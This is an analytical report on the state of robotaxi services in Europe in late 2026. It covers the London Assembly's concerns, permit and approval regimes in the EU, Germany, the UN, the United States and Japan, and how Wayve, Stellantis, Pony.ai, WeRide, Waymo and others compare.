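The London Assembly Transport Committee said in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) that it had not heard enough evidence to persuade it that London should welcome driverless passenger services.

#### Safety

The committee was not convinced that safety studies from American cities would apply to London's complicated streets. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the companies' claims. The committee also received evidence describing cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres.

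These doubts apply even more strongly to Wayve, which has no driverless record like Waymo's for London to argue about.

Christian Wolmar, a transport writer and long-standing sceptic, calls the safety claims of Waymo and others "flimsy in the extreme" because they measure only how well the cars avoid collisions (Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*). This goes too far, as a safety regulator would hope to see a large fall in injury crashes. His better argument is that a robotaxi could be safer than other cars and still expose passengers who switch from public transport to more danger than the bus did.

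In a statement accompanying the new regulations in April, the government minister Simon Lightwood promised that the safety of these services would be independently assessed, monitored and enforced (Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*).

#### Congestion

The committee fears that driverless cars could delay buses and block junctions. Wolmar reports that Tumlin told it robotaxis had increased congestion in San Francisco, partly by stopping in the road when they couldn't decide what to do. Wolmar also cycled past a test car in London that was stuck in a one-way street behind someone parking, but he doesn't name the company testing it.

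The other concern is how far robotaxis drive empty. Suppose a robotaxi drives 3 kilometres to collect a passenger and then carries her for 5. Traffic hardly changes if she would otherwise have taken an ordinary Uber, which also has to collect her, but the robotaxi adds 8 kilometres if she would have taken the bus. The effect on London therefore depends mostly on which services the robotaxis take passengers from, and nobody can learn that from a supervised fleet of 15. The committee wants operators to report their empty mileage, which would help.

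Thomas Ableman, a former TfL strategy director, told the committee that the safety debate was crowding out the question of whether robotaxis would be useful (GB News' *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse*). He argued that London should decide how to use them instead of leaving that decision to the companies.

#### Wheelchair users and other passengers

The committee found that none of the driverless cars on trial in London can take someone in a wheelchair. Without a driver, nobody would be there to help an older or disabled passenger get in, whereas Wayve's drivers can currently help with a door or a bag. The Act requires the government to consider whether a permit would improve understanding of how to serve disabled people. Permit holders must also report on what they do for disabled people, but neither duty guarantees an accessible car. The vans that Stellantis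 is preparing for driverless use should be easier to adapt than a Mach-E, but the company has not announced a wheelchair-accessible version with Wayve's software.

The committee also heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger who is assaulted, coerced or taken ill during a ride. A remote operator can call an ambulance or stop the car but can't separate two people on the back seat.

#### Emergency services

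Witnesses described poor coordination between driverless cars and emergency crews. Wolmar mentions an incident in London involving ambulances, again without naming a company. A human driver who sees blue lights can mount the kerb or follow a police officer's shouted instruction, and a driverless car needs to be able to respond in an equivalent way.

Government guidance strongly advises permit applicants to talk to the emergency services but doesn't require those services to respond, according to Highways News' *No safety driver required*. DVSA's own consultation partly closes this gap. The committee wants TfL to insist on clear plans before consenting.

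#### Drivers' jobs

Private hire drivers told the committee that they were desperately worried about their livelihoods, and the committee asked TfL to seek funding for a fair transition, including retraining. Ministers estimate that the self-driving industry could create nearly 40,000 British jobs by 2035 and add £42 billion to the economy, Ingham reports. That is only about a tenth of the number of licensed taxi and private hire drivers in Britain, which is more than 380,000 according to GB News' *London watchdog investigates robotaxi plans amid public safety concerns*. All of those drivers are very unlikely to lose their work by 2035, but even a much smaller loss could outweigh the gain, and many of the new jobs would probably need different skills.

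Each car in the London trial needs a driver, so the trial can't save Uber drivers' pay. That saving is a large part of the commercial case for robotaxis.

#### The companies' replies

Waymo responded to London's concerns with a document called "Vision for London", in which the company says it is ready to work with the city "to earn its consent", Wright reports. Uber and Wayve had told the committee during its inquiry that they would start with licensed drivers and without full autonomy. They do not appear to have published a detailed answer to its October findings. Uber requires every self-driving car on its app to meet the company's safety guidelines, but these do not replace the plans that the committee wants TfL to demand.

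### Who should control the permits?

The committee wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit the number of cars when the full regime begins in 2027. *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* reports that Russell had already argued that ministers should hand over full control of driverless taxi trials.

Simon Connick, deputy director of the government's centre for self-driving vehicles, defended the present system in June. He wrote that national permits keep safety standards consistent and leave the decision to people with the necessary expertise, as the Law Commissions had recommended. Existing licences are also a poor fit, because a hired car that drives itself to a destination is hard to distinguish from a taxi. Connick saw no plans to change TfL's role, though the government would keep it under review.

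Connick's argument is strong on vehicle safety but weaker on traffic. London gains nothing from retesting a braking system that a national agency has already approved. But how many cars Oxford Circus can absorb is a local question, and TfL currently has to answer it once, before it has seen the service operate. Letting TfL control fleet size while national agencies handle vehicle safety would address both concerns. The government also owns shares in Wayve through the British Business Bank, which is another reason to let someone else judge the effect on London.

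London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, is also seeking more powers for TfL, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). He has raised a possible fleet cap, citing congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods, but has not proposed a number. There is some public support for caution. In a June YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners, 42% opposed driverless passenger vehicles and 29% supported them.

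Business groups want fewer obstacles, and BusinessLDN (2026), which represents London employers, asked for a clear route to market that would support investment. A low cap on the number of cars could be a serious problem for Uber and Wayve, because the cost of a control room and support staff is much easier to bear when it is spread across thousands of cars.

On 3 December the London Assembly called on Khan and TfL to study a model led by public transport instead (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). Wayve might be able to license its software for that model too, but Uber's role would be less obvious.

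## What must happen before the service can run in other countries?

A Level 4 taxi service needs a car that meets the local vehicle rules, permission to run it without a driver, and a licence to carry passengers. Different authorities usually decide on each. By early December 2026, Wayve and Uber did not appear to have permission for driverless rides in any country. The public could book a Wayve car through Uber only in London, and a supervised pilot in Tokyo was due next.

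### Approving the car in the European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how a manufacturer gets type approval for a driverless system. It covers vehicles that operate within a predefined area, as a robotaxi would, as well as fixed routes and automated parking. The manufacturer must show how the car handles ordinary traffic, rare dangers such as low sun glaring into the cameras, and broken parts. The manufacturer must also report on safety once the cars are in use.

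The car must not create more risk than a manually driven vehicle in "comparable transportation services". For a robotaxi, that presumably means a taxi or an ordinary Uber rather than the average private car, though reliable data on taxi drivers' crash rates is scarce.

The regulation also limits what people can do when the software gets stuck. Someone in a control room may confirm a manoeuvre while the car is stationary and, after an emergency stop, may instruct it to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h, but may not drive it. A car that keeps its steering wheel can switch between human and automated driving only when stationary, so Wayve couldn't have a person take over at a difficult junction while the car is moving.

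Software relevant to the approval gets its own identification number. Wayve regularly retrains its driving model, and a new model could well need at least partial reassessment before Wayve could use it in the taxis.

#### The limit of 1,500 cars

A manufacturer can register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type in the EU each year. In the 2022 regulation, the European Commission planned to write rules for unlimited production by July 2024. In a parliamentary answer in May 2025, it instead promised to lift the limit for automated valet parking that year and for other uses by 2026 (European Commission, 2025).

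The EU appears to have lifted its production limit only for cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added safety requirements for cars that do this at up to 30 km/h, and its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) allowed unlimited production of them. Robotaxis still seemed to be subject to the limit in early December.

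The limit of 1,500 new cars a year won't delay a first launch. Ten European cities could share that number and get 150 cars each, while Wayve has about a dozen in London. In an answer published by the association EFA (2026), the European Commission called the limit the biggest remaining barrier to highly automated vehicles, but said it was far above current deployment levels.

The limit matters more to Stellantis, which needs large volumes to recover the cost of adapting a car. It would need at least four calendar years to register 5,000 robotaxis of one type in the EU. It could register them faster by using a van and a small car as separate types, but it would have to get both approved.

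### National permission: the example of Germany

EU approval of the car does not include permission to run a taxi service with it. Under the 2022 regulation, member states can still control how driverless vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport, and they don't have to set aside areas for them. *Implementation of EU 2022/1426*, a summary report on policy questions, calls the EU framework "complete and unambiguous" but says that countries should also amend their own rules.

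Germany created its own approval procedure for driverless vehicles before the EU did, with a law in 2021 and a detailed ordinance in 2022. Suppose Uber wanted to offer driverless Stellantis vans with Wayve's software in Stuttgart. Under the German procedure, the manufacturer would apply to the Federal Motor Transport Authority for an operating permit for the van. The responsible authority in the state of Baden-Württemberg would then have to approve the operating area, meaning the streets on which the van would drive itself. After that, the owner could register the van for driverless use. Expanding to Munich would require Bavaria to approve another area.

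German law also requires a "technical supervisor", a qualified person who can approve a manoeuvre that the van proposes or switch off the automated driving. The supervisor doesn't have to watch each van continuously. The van's keeper has to insure the supervisor as well as the van, check the van each day it operates, and inspect it fully every 90 days. Uber would need to know who the keeper was before it could launch, and the June agreement doesn't specify this.

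In Germany, carrying paying passengers requires a separate permit under the Passenger Transport Act. Ordinary hire cars, including those that work for Uber, generally have to return to base after a trip unless they have another booking. A robotaxi under the same rule would drive more kilometres without passengers.

Other EU countries have their own procedures. On 8 June 2026, ministers agreed to work on common approval principles and coordinated permits. The European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026) lists 18 countries, including Germany, France and Italy but not Spain. (electrive's *17 EU member states eye ‘cross-border’ autonomous driving tests* (2026) counts one too few.) The declaration is non-binding and focuses on public transport, freight and logistics. It may make later applications easier, but an operator with permission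 in Stuttgart would still have to apply in Paris.

### The new United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case showing that its cars don't create unreasonable risk. It must support the case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and keep monitoring the cars after launch.

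The forum adopted two sets of rules because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's certificates, including Britain, Japan and the EU's members. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries with other systems. The United States and China helped lead the work on it, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country that votes for a Global Technical Regulation agrees to start the process of putting it into national law but doesn't have to finish.

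Regulation 185 was probably not yet in force in early December. Under the treaty that governs it, a new regulation takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the member countries, unless more than a fifth of them object. Each country can then decide whether to apply it.

Many older vehicle regulations also assume that someone is in the driver's seat. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that, by June, expert groups had proposed 92 amendments to 88 existing regulations. They were still working on issues such as special marker lamps for automated cars.

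Regulation 185 could eventually save Wayve and Stellantis a lot of repeated work, because a country that applies it should be able to accept technical evidence already approved elsewhere. Running a taxi service will still require local permission. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

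### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. No federal agency approves a car or its driving software before it goes on sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can usually meet the standards, but one without those parts may need an exemption. Federal law has limited these exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

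Stellantis would have to make sure that any robotaxi it offered in the United States met American standards, which differ from Europe's. The midsize van it is preparing could need considerable work, because Stellantis designed it for the European market.

In the US, the states decide whether a car may run without a driver. Texas long required very little, but a 2025 law requires driverless operators to get state authorisation. California is much stricter and divides the decision between two agencies.

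The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. Before driverless testing, a company must notify the local authorities, set up a communication link with the car, and explain to police and fire crews how to deal with it. The company also needs $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. In 2025 the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage.

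The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers. It issues pilot permits for free rides and deployment permits for paid rides, each with or without a driver. A driverless service also needs a passenger safety plan that covers people with disabilities.

Cities can object but have no veto. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, against the city's wishes. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. A regulator that loses trust in a company can therefore stop its service immediately, even if the company has every permit.

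Waymo got California's first driverless testing permit in October 2018 and took almost five years to reach those paid rides in San Francisco. The commission approved its expansion to Los Angeles less than seven months later. Wayve might move faster because regulators now know more about robotaxis, but it would still have to go through each stage.

### Japan and the Tokyo pilot

Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023, when an amended Road Traffic Act came into force. The transport ministry must approve the car's automated driving equipment and the conditions in which it may work. The operator then applies for permission to run the service from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The commission consults the mayors of the municipalities concerned.

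In Japan, the operator must appoint someone to monitor the service, either in the car or remotely, and have people ready to go to the scene of an accident. It also needs a licence under passenger transport law to charge fares. The country's first Level 4 permit went to a service in Eiheiji in May 2023. Its small electric carts ran at about 12 km/h along a fixed path, which is much simpler than driving a taxi across Tokyo.

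Wayve, Uber and Nissan signed a memorandum of understanding for a Tokyo pilot on 12 March 2026. Barchart's *Wayve, Uber and Nissan announce collaboration on robotaxis* describes their plan to offer Nissan Leaf cars with the AI Driver through Uber's app by late 2026. The cars will carry a trained safety operator, and the trial needs approval from the authorities, according to Columbia Gorge News (2026). Because the operator will supervise the car, the pilot should not need the Level 4 permit, so its launch would not mean that Wayve had met Japan's requirements for driverless taxis.

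In August Uber chose a local taxi company, Hinomaru Kotsu, to run the depots and charging (Holloway, 2026, *Uber taps Hinomaru Kotsu to run Tokyo robotaxi pilot fleet*). The choice makes sense because a Japanese taxi company already has licences, garages and experience with the local rules. On 4 September, *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (News On Japan, 2026) still gave the end of 2026 as the target for the trial. By early December the companies did not appear to have announced the first ride, which left them less than four weeks to meet the target.

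### The other ten cities

Stellantis said in June that Wayve and Uber planned rides in London, Tokyo and "ten other cities around the world starting this year". The companies do not appear to have named any of the ten or started public rides in them. Under that wording, they committed only to starting the programme in 2026, which they did with the London launch.

Kendall's February target of 10 cities during 2026 was more ambitious. With only London open in early December, Wayve was almost certain to miss it.

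The ten are also not necessarily the places where Stellantis's cars would run, because Wayve and Uber made their plan before the June agreement.

### Does software without HD maps expand faster?

Stellantis says in its announcement that Wayve's software can adapt to new regions "without relying on city-by-city mapping or re-engineering", so the service can expand faster and at lower cost. The claim about cost is easier to defend than the one about speed, because Wayve doesn't have to make and update HD maps. Not needing these maps also lets Wayve begin supervised tests sooner.

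Launching the service can still take a long time after the software first drives in a new country. By Kendall's account, Wayve's software first drove a Nissan in Tokyo around May 2025. Some 18 months later, the Uber pilot there had yet to carry passengers, even though it will have a safety operator. The companies used some of the time to prepare the cars and find a fleet operator, and mapping can't have caused the delay.

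Most of the remaining work depends on local institutions:

| | Germany | California | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car | EU type approval or a German operating permit | Manufacturer certifies it | Transport ministry approves the automated equipment |
| Driving without a driver | State authority approves the area | DMV grants permits in stages | Prefecture's public safety commission grants a permit |
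| Carrying paying passengers | Passenger transport permit | Public Utilities Commission permit | Passenger transport licence |

Approvals take time whether or not the software uses a map. If mapping a city takes three months and getting permission takes nine, a company that does both at once can open after nine months, just as it could without a map. Doing without the map saves money but brings the launch forward only if mapping is the slowest task. That could be the case in a later city where the operator already has permission, a depot and staff. Wayve's advantage from not needing a map should therefore be larger when it expands within a country than when it enters a new one.

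Wayve will have to show that its safety evidence covers each new city's conditions, such as trams, steep hills or snow, even if its software can drive there without a detailed map. German authorities approve particular operating areas, and EU rules limit a robotaxi to a predefined area. Good results elsewhere can reduce the new testing needed, but it isn't clear by how much.

Setting up a depot can take longer than mapping the service area. If 100 electric taxis each drive 300 kilometres a day and use 0.18 kilowatt-hours per kilometre (invented but realistic figures), they need 5,400 kilowatt-hours a day. Charging them in six hours overnight takes 900 kilowatts, and the operator may have to wait months for a grid connection of that size. It also has to hire cleaners and mechanics.

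A control room can serve several cities, but its staff need to speak the passengers' languages and know whom to call when a car blocks a tram line. Insurers have to price the risk with little local data. In places such as London, where the transport authority can refuse consent, the operator also has to persuade local officials that the service is worthwhile.

Waymo uses HD maps and offers paid rides in about a dozen cities, which is the best evidence that maps don't prevent expansion. Waymo's growth doesn't show that maps help, because it started earlier and has spent far more money. The claim that Wayve's approach expands faster is still a forecast, because Wayve has not yet gone from a first supervised drive to a paid driverless ride in any city. A fair test would compare how long each company takes to do this in a new city.

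## Who is ahead in Europe's robotaxi race?

Pony.ai and its Croatian partner Verne are ahead on the hardest part, carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. They have done this in Zagreb since September 2026, though only with invited passengers on one route. Wayve has carried Uber's customers in London, also since September, but always with a licensed driver. Stellantis does not appear to have a car in any public robotaxi service. Waymo has far more driverless experience than any of them but had not opened a service in Europe by early December.

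### What counts as being ahead

Robotaxi companies tend to advertise whichever number suits them. WeRide counts the countries that have given it permits, Pony.ai counts the cars it hopes to deploy, and Wayve counts the cities where it has tested. None of these numbers measures how close a company is to offering the public a driverless taxi.

The size of a fleet means little unless we know whether its cars have safety drivers, since running ten driverless cars is a greater achievement than running 100 supervised ones. Paid rides show that a company can get licences, take bookings and keep its cars clean and charged, but they are weak evidence of how good the software is if a driver is on board. Permits also differ, as some allow a company to charge for driverless rides and others allow only testing with an operator in every car.

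Vehicle supply and money affect how fast a company can grow once its software works. They matter less before then.

The best single test is therefore whether a company offers driverless rides that anyone can book. No robotaxi company appeared to have done so in Europe by early December.

### The projects in June and December 2026

The December column gives the latest published status, which for some projects dates from the autumn. A dash means no reliable fleet figure was available.

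| City | Software and vehicle | App | Mid-June | Early December | Cars | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Zagreb | Pony.ai; Arcfox Alpha T5 | Verne; Uber since August | Paid rides with an operator | Paid rides with an operator; driverless tests with invited passengers | – | Driverless rides across the service area |
| London | Wayve; Ford Mustang Mach-E | Uber | Supervised tests | Paid rides with a licensed driver | 12–15 | Driverless permit |
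| London | Waymo; Jaguar I-Pace | Waymo | Supervised tests | No public rides | – | Driverless permit |
| London | Baidu; RT6 | Freenow, Uber | Planned | Supervised tests | – | Public rides in 2027 |
| Madrid | WeRide; GXR | Uber | Planned | Supervised tests and mapping | 20 | Paid rides, due by the end of 2026 |
| Zurich | WeRide | Uber | Planned | No launch found | – | Regulatory clearance |
| Munich | Waymo | Waymo | Not announced | Mapping and supervised tests, due to start in autumn | – | Service in 2027 |
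| Munich | Momenta and Autobrains, separately | Uber | Planned | No public rides found | – | Supervised rides |
| Hamburg and Oslo | Mobileye; Volkswagen ID. Buzz AD | MOIA, Ruter | Supervised tests | No driverless service found | – | Approval to run without a driver |
| Luxembourg | Pony.ai; Stellantis van | Bolt | Test programme begins | No public service found | – | Driverless readiness, no date |

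Uber appears in most of these projects.

### Zagreb

Verne is one of the companies around Mate Rimac, the Croatian maker of electric supercars. The public has been able to book and pay for its robotaxis since 8 April 2026, according to *Pony.ai launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi in Zagreb* (2026), a Pony.ai press release. Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) adds that trained operators rode in the cars and that the service initially covered only some districts.

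Uber added these cars to its app on 19 August (Popa, 2026, *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb*). Wayve's London service followed about two weeks later, making it Uber's second in Europe. Verne had been selling supervised rides for almost five months when Wayve started.

On 10 September Pony.ai and Verne began carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Their announcement, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026), describes a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport. Verne's staff monitor the cars remotely. The companies plan to extend the driverless routes to the whole service area.

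*Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom* (Matanović, 2026), a report in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, explains that the driverless rides in Zagreb are not yet commercial and that neither Verne's app nor Uber's offers them. The announcement likewise refers to "invited passengers" and "test rides". *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* (Popa, 2026) reports that passengers book the rides through Uber, but that appears to be a mistake.

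The Zagreb operation is still small. By 10 September its cars had driven more than 200,000 kilometres and completed several thousand customer rides. If "several thousand" means 5,000, the cars drove 40 kilometres per ride, almost twice the length of the airport route, so much of the distance must have been testing or driving to collect passengers. An operator was on board for nearly all of it.

In its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, Pony.ai (2026) still reported totals of more than 200,000 kilometres and several thousand rides at the end of October. The figures are too vague to show how much the service grew after the driverless tests began, or how many of the rides were driverless.

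Even so, these tests are the most advanced robotaxi project in Europe for which there is good evidence, because Pony.ai and a regulator were willing to put passengers in a car on public roads with nobody ready to take over the driving.

### London

London attracts so many of these companies partly because it is one of the world's largest ride-hailing markets, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026). In June, AFP's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (2026) described Wayve as racing to beat Waymo there.

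Wayve opened to the public first, but with a driver. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo planned to start commercial service in September. By the end of that month, no company had a driverless permit.

Waymo's missed date is therefore weak evidence about its software. Waymo could presumably have used private hire licences and drivers, as Wayve and Uber did. It had less reason to, because it already runs a commercial service in the United States and so has less to learn about bookings or passengers from supervised rides. Wayve is ahead in London on public rides, but not on readiness to remove the driver.

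Baidu, one of the largest robotaxi operators in China, is further behind in London. It began road tests there in July with Uber and Lyft, the American ride-hailing company that owns Freenow, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London* reports that the tests with Freenow are in the borough of Brent and have safety operators in the cars.

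Baidu and Lyft hope to carry the public and remove the operators in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) reported in late October that they had no confirmed launch date. Baidu would supply its RT6 car and technical support, while Lyft would run the marketplace and daily operations. Uber therefore has a second possible supplier of robotaxis in London, where it launched with Wayve.

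Pony.ai also wants to enter Britain. In its November results, the company said it was preparing in London and already testing on roads in Manchester. It says its focus abroad is on places with high fares, which is sensible because a robotaxi can earn more per kilometre there with much the same hardware.

### WeRide's permits

WeRide has more European permits than most of its rivals, but the permits allow very different things. On 10 September it announced Spain's first licence for a Level 4 passenger car, jointly with Uber and the fleet operator AVOMO. 新浪汽车's *文远知行获西班牙首张L4级自动驾驶乘用车运营牌照 Robotaxi商业化服务年内上线* (2026), a Chinese report of the announcement, says each car will carry a safety operator in the first phase. *WeRide and Uber get Spain's first Level 4 driving permit* (Popa, 2026) puts the number of cars at 20.

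In October, *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (Monika, 2026) reported that the companies still planned to open the Madrid service by the end of the year. WeRide's results of 20 November, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), describe the licence as permission to test and as the formal start of mapping in Madrid. The schedule looks tight, because WeRide would have had about three and a half months after getting the licence to map the area, test the cars and open to the public.

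WeRide also lists permits in Switzerland, Belgium and France, but the Belgian and French ones probably have little to do with robotaxis. 新浪汽车 calls the Spanish licence the first national one in the EU for the GXR, WeRide's robotaxi, even though Belgium and France, both EU members, had already given the company permits. WeRide's results list its Belgian operation and a partnership with the French public transport operator Keolis under Robobus, its self-driving minibus.

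WeRide and Uber announced a Zurich robotaxi service on 17 June, the same day Uber announced its agreement with Wayve and Stellantis. Gasgoo's *Zurich Gives Green Light to Robotaxis* (2026) reported that the service would start later in the year, subject to regulatory clearance. It had apparently not opened by late November, since WeRide's results still described Madrid as preparation for its first joint launch in Europe.

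凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026), a Chinese report on WeRide's third-quarter results, nevertheless lists the canton of Zurich among the places where the company offers robotaxi rides. This probably refers to a separate project with Swiss Federal Railways. In its update on Switzerland and Slovakia, WeRide reports more than 20,000 Level 4 trips by the end of September. Nearly all of them must have been in Switzerland, because the Slovak minibuses had only just arrived and started testing.

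That is several times as many trips as Verne had reported in Zagreb, and it may make the Swiss operation Europe's busiest. But WeRide does not separate robotaxi trips from minibus trips or specify how many had a safety operator on board, so the total is poor evidence of driverless operation, though it is good evidence of regular service.

### Germany, Norway and Luxembourg

Waymo announced in August that it would expand to Munich. It had set up subsidiaries in several European countries over the summer, according to Holt's *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027* (2026). It planned to start by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

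Verne had been selling rides in Croatia, an EU country, since April, so the headline of Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026) is wrong if supervised services count. Uber plans to offer robotaxis in Munich through separate projects with Momenta, the Chinese company that also supplies Mercedes-Benz, and Autobrains, an Israeli developer. Neither project appeared to be offering public rides by early December.

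MOIA, Volkswagen's robotaxi and ride-pooling subsidiary, is probably the closest European comparison for Stellantis. It is working on services in Hamburg and Oslo with the ID. Buzz AD, an electric van that Volkswagen designed for driverless use and that runs Mobileye's software. Volkswagen presented the production version in 2025, with 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars. Stellantis has not yet said which car would use Wayve's software.

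Volkswagen's plan also has fewer gaps. The company builds the van, owns MOIA, which will manage the service, and has one software supplier for the project, Mobileye. It bears more of the cost than Stellantis does and has more to lose if Mobileye is late. MOIA doesn't appear to have opened a driverless service in either city. Pony.ai claimed in September to have run Europe's first driverless robotaxi rides with passengers, which would be false if MOIA had done so first.

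Bolt depends on Pony.ai's software and a Stellantis van for its tests in Luxembourg, and its proposed service in Greater Paris would not start until 2028. Bolt is behind Uber on public rides, although a successful programme in Luxembourg could let it skip selling supervised trips.

Tesla offers supervised driving in Europe to people who own its cars. It may collect more European driving data this way than any robotaxi company, but its owners' trips don't count as robotaxi rides, and it does not appear to run a taxi service on the continent.

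### Does Europe have a driverless service yet?

The London Assembly Transport Committee wrote in October that fully autonomous passenger services had yet to launch in Europe. For robotaxis, this was right if "service" means one the public can book, because the driverless cars in Zagreb carried only invited passengers.

The statement is less certain for passenger transport in general. WeRide reported in November that its minibus at Zurich Airport was now running without a safety operator on board. It called this one of Europe's first fully driverless Robobus services, which suggests there may be others. The company doesn't say when driverless service began, so it may have begun after the committee finished its report. It also doesn't say whether the public can ride the bus.

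Automating an airport minibus on a fixed route is much easier than automating a taxi that has to cross a city. The committee's wording is too broad because such a minibus exists, but this doesn't change the position for London, where a robotaxi would have to handle thousands of different streets. The permits don't contradict the committee, since the Spanish one covers supervised testing and the Belgian and French ones seem to concern minibuses.

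### The yardstick: America and China

Waymo had paid service in about a dozen American cities by July, and Las Vegas was its fourth new one in the first half of September. Its cars had covered 437 million kilometres without a driver by the end of June, more than 2,000 times the distance the Zagreb fleet had covered by September.

The largest Chinese companies also operate at a scale nobody has approached in Europe. Baidu's service covered 30 cities by October, according to a Chinese business site's analysis of Pony.ai (虎嗅网, *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正*, 2026). WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis worldwide at the end of October, including about 600 in the Middle East, and its Guangzhou robotaxis averaged 21 trips a day each.

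Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, up from 1,975 at the end of June (AutoTechInsight, *Pony.ai reports second-quarter robo-taxi revenue up 691.2% to $12.1 million*). It added an average of between eight and nine cars a day over those three months, so two days' additions would have exceeded Wayve's entire London fleet. Pony.ai runs driverless commercial services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen and has covered more than 40 million driverless kilometres, according to Sia's *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb* (2026).

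Some caution about the Chinese fleets is reasonable, as Pony.ai and WeRide both still lose money. Both report that their average robotaxi covers its own costs in Guangzhou, but 虎嗅网 notes that Pony.ai's calculation leaves out research at headquarters, the cost of starting in new cities, and expansion abroad. 虎嗅网 also attributes much of Pony.ai's recent growth in product revenue to deliveries of complete robotaxis to partners, who may not order more if the cars don't earn enough.

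Their plans for Europe are also much larger than their operations there. Pony.ai's September announcement mentioned more than 4,000 robotaxis for markets outside China, including over 2,000 with Uber in Europe. In its November results, the company described the 4,000 as still under negotiation. These cars are still only planned, like the 5,000 that Stellantis hopes to build for Uber and Nvidia.

### Where Wayve and Stellantis stand

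This comparison covers Wayve and Stellantis separately because they have different strengths and have not yet put a robotaxi on the road together.

| Measure | Wayve | Stellantis | Strongest rival in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars on the road | 12–15 in public service | Test vans, number not given | WeRide, with 20 test cars in Madrid |
| Paid public rides | Since September, supervised | None found | Verne and Pony.ai, since April, supervised |
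| Driverless passenger rides | None | None found | Pony.ai and Verne, by invitation |
| Permits | Ordinary private hire licences | No driverless permit found | Pony.ai and Verne, for driverless tests |
| Vehicle supply | Depends on partners | Can mass-produce vans and small cars | Volkswagen, with a finished design |
| Money | About $2.6 billion raised since 2017 | Robotaxi budget undisclosed | Waymo, which raised $16 billion in February |

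Wayve is among the leaders in public rides, but the numbers are tiny everywhere, and one order of 50 cars would change the ranking. It is clearly behind Pony.ai, Waymo, Baidu and WeRide in driverless operation, which all four have already achieved outside Europe.

Money is a relative strength for Wayve. WeRide held about 4.66 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) in cash and similar assets at the end of September, down from 7.13 billion at the end of 2025, by 凤凰网's calculation. If the total kept falling at that pace, it would last about 17 months. If WeRide instead lost 337 million yuan each quarter, its adjusted loss for the third quarter, the money would last about three and a half years. Its finance chief says the company has enough for more than four years, which is more plausible if part of the fall in cash was a one-off.

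Wayve probably had around $2 billion after its April investment, since it had spent little of its 2024 funding round by February. It can therefore fund delays for longer than WeRide can, but it can't outspend Waymo.

Stellantis's place in the race depends more on the vehicles it could supply than on any it has delivered. The services already carrying the public in Zagreb and London use Chinese Arcfox cars and Fords. Stellantis's most concrete European robotaxi work is with Pony.ai in Luxembourg, so it is helping one of Wayve's strongest competitors. If Pony.ai reaches driverless operation first, Stellantis could still sell its vans, but Wayve would earn nothing from them.

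### Can a late starter catch up?

Wayve's best argument is that no company has a large lead in Europe yet. Verne's driverless route is 22 kilometres long, Waymo has no European passengers, and Baidu doesn't expect any in London until 2027. Permission to operate in Croatia doesn't let Pony.ai operate in France, and the EU's yearly limit on driverless vehicles of one type could restrict its plan for 2,000 cars in Europe.

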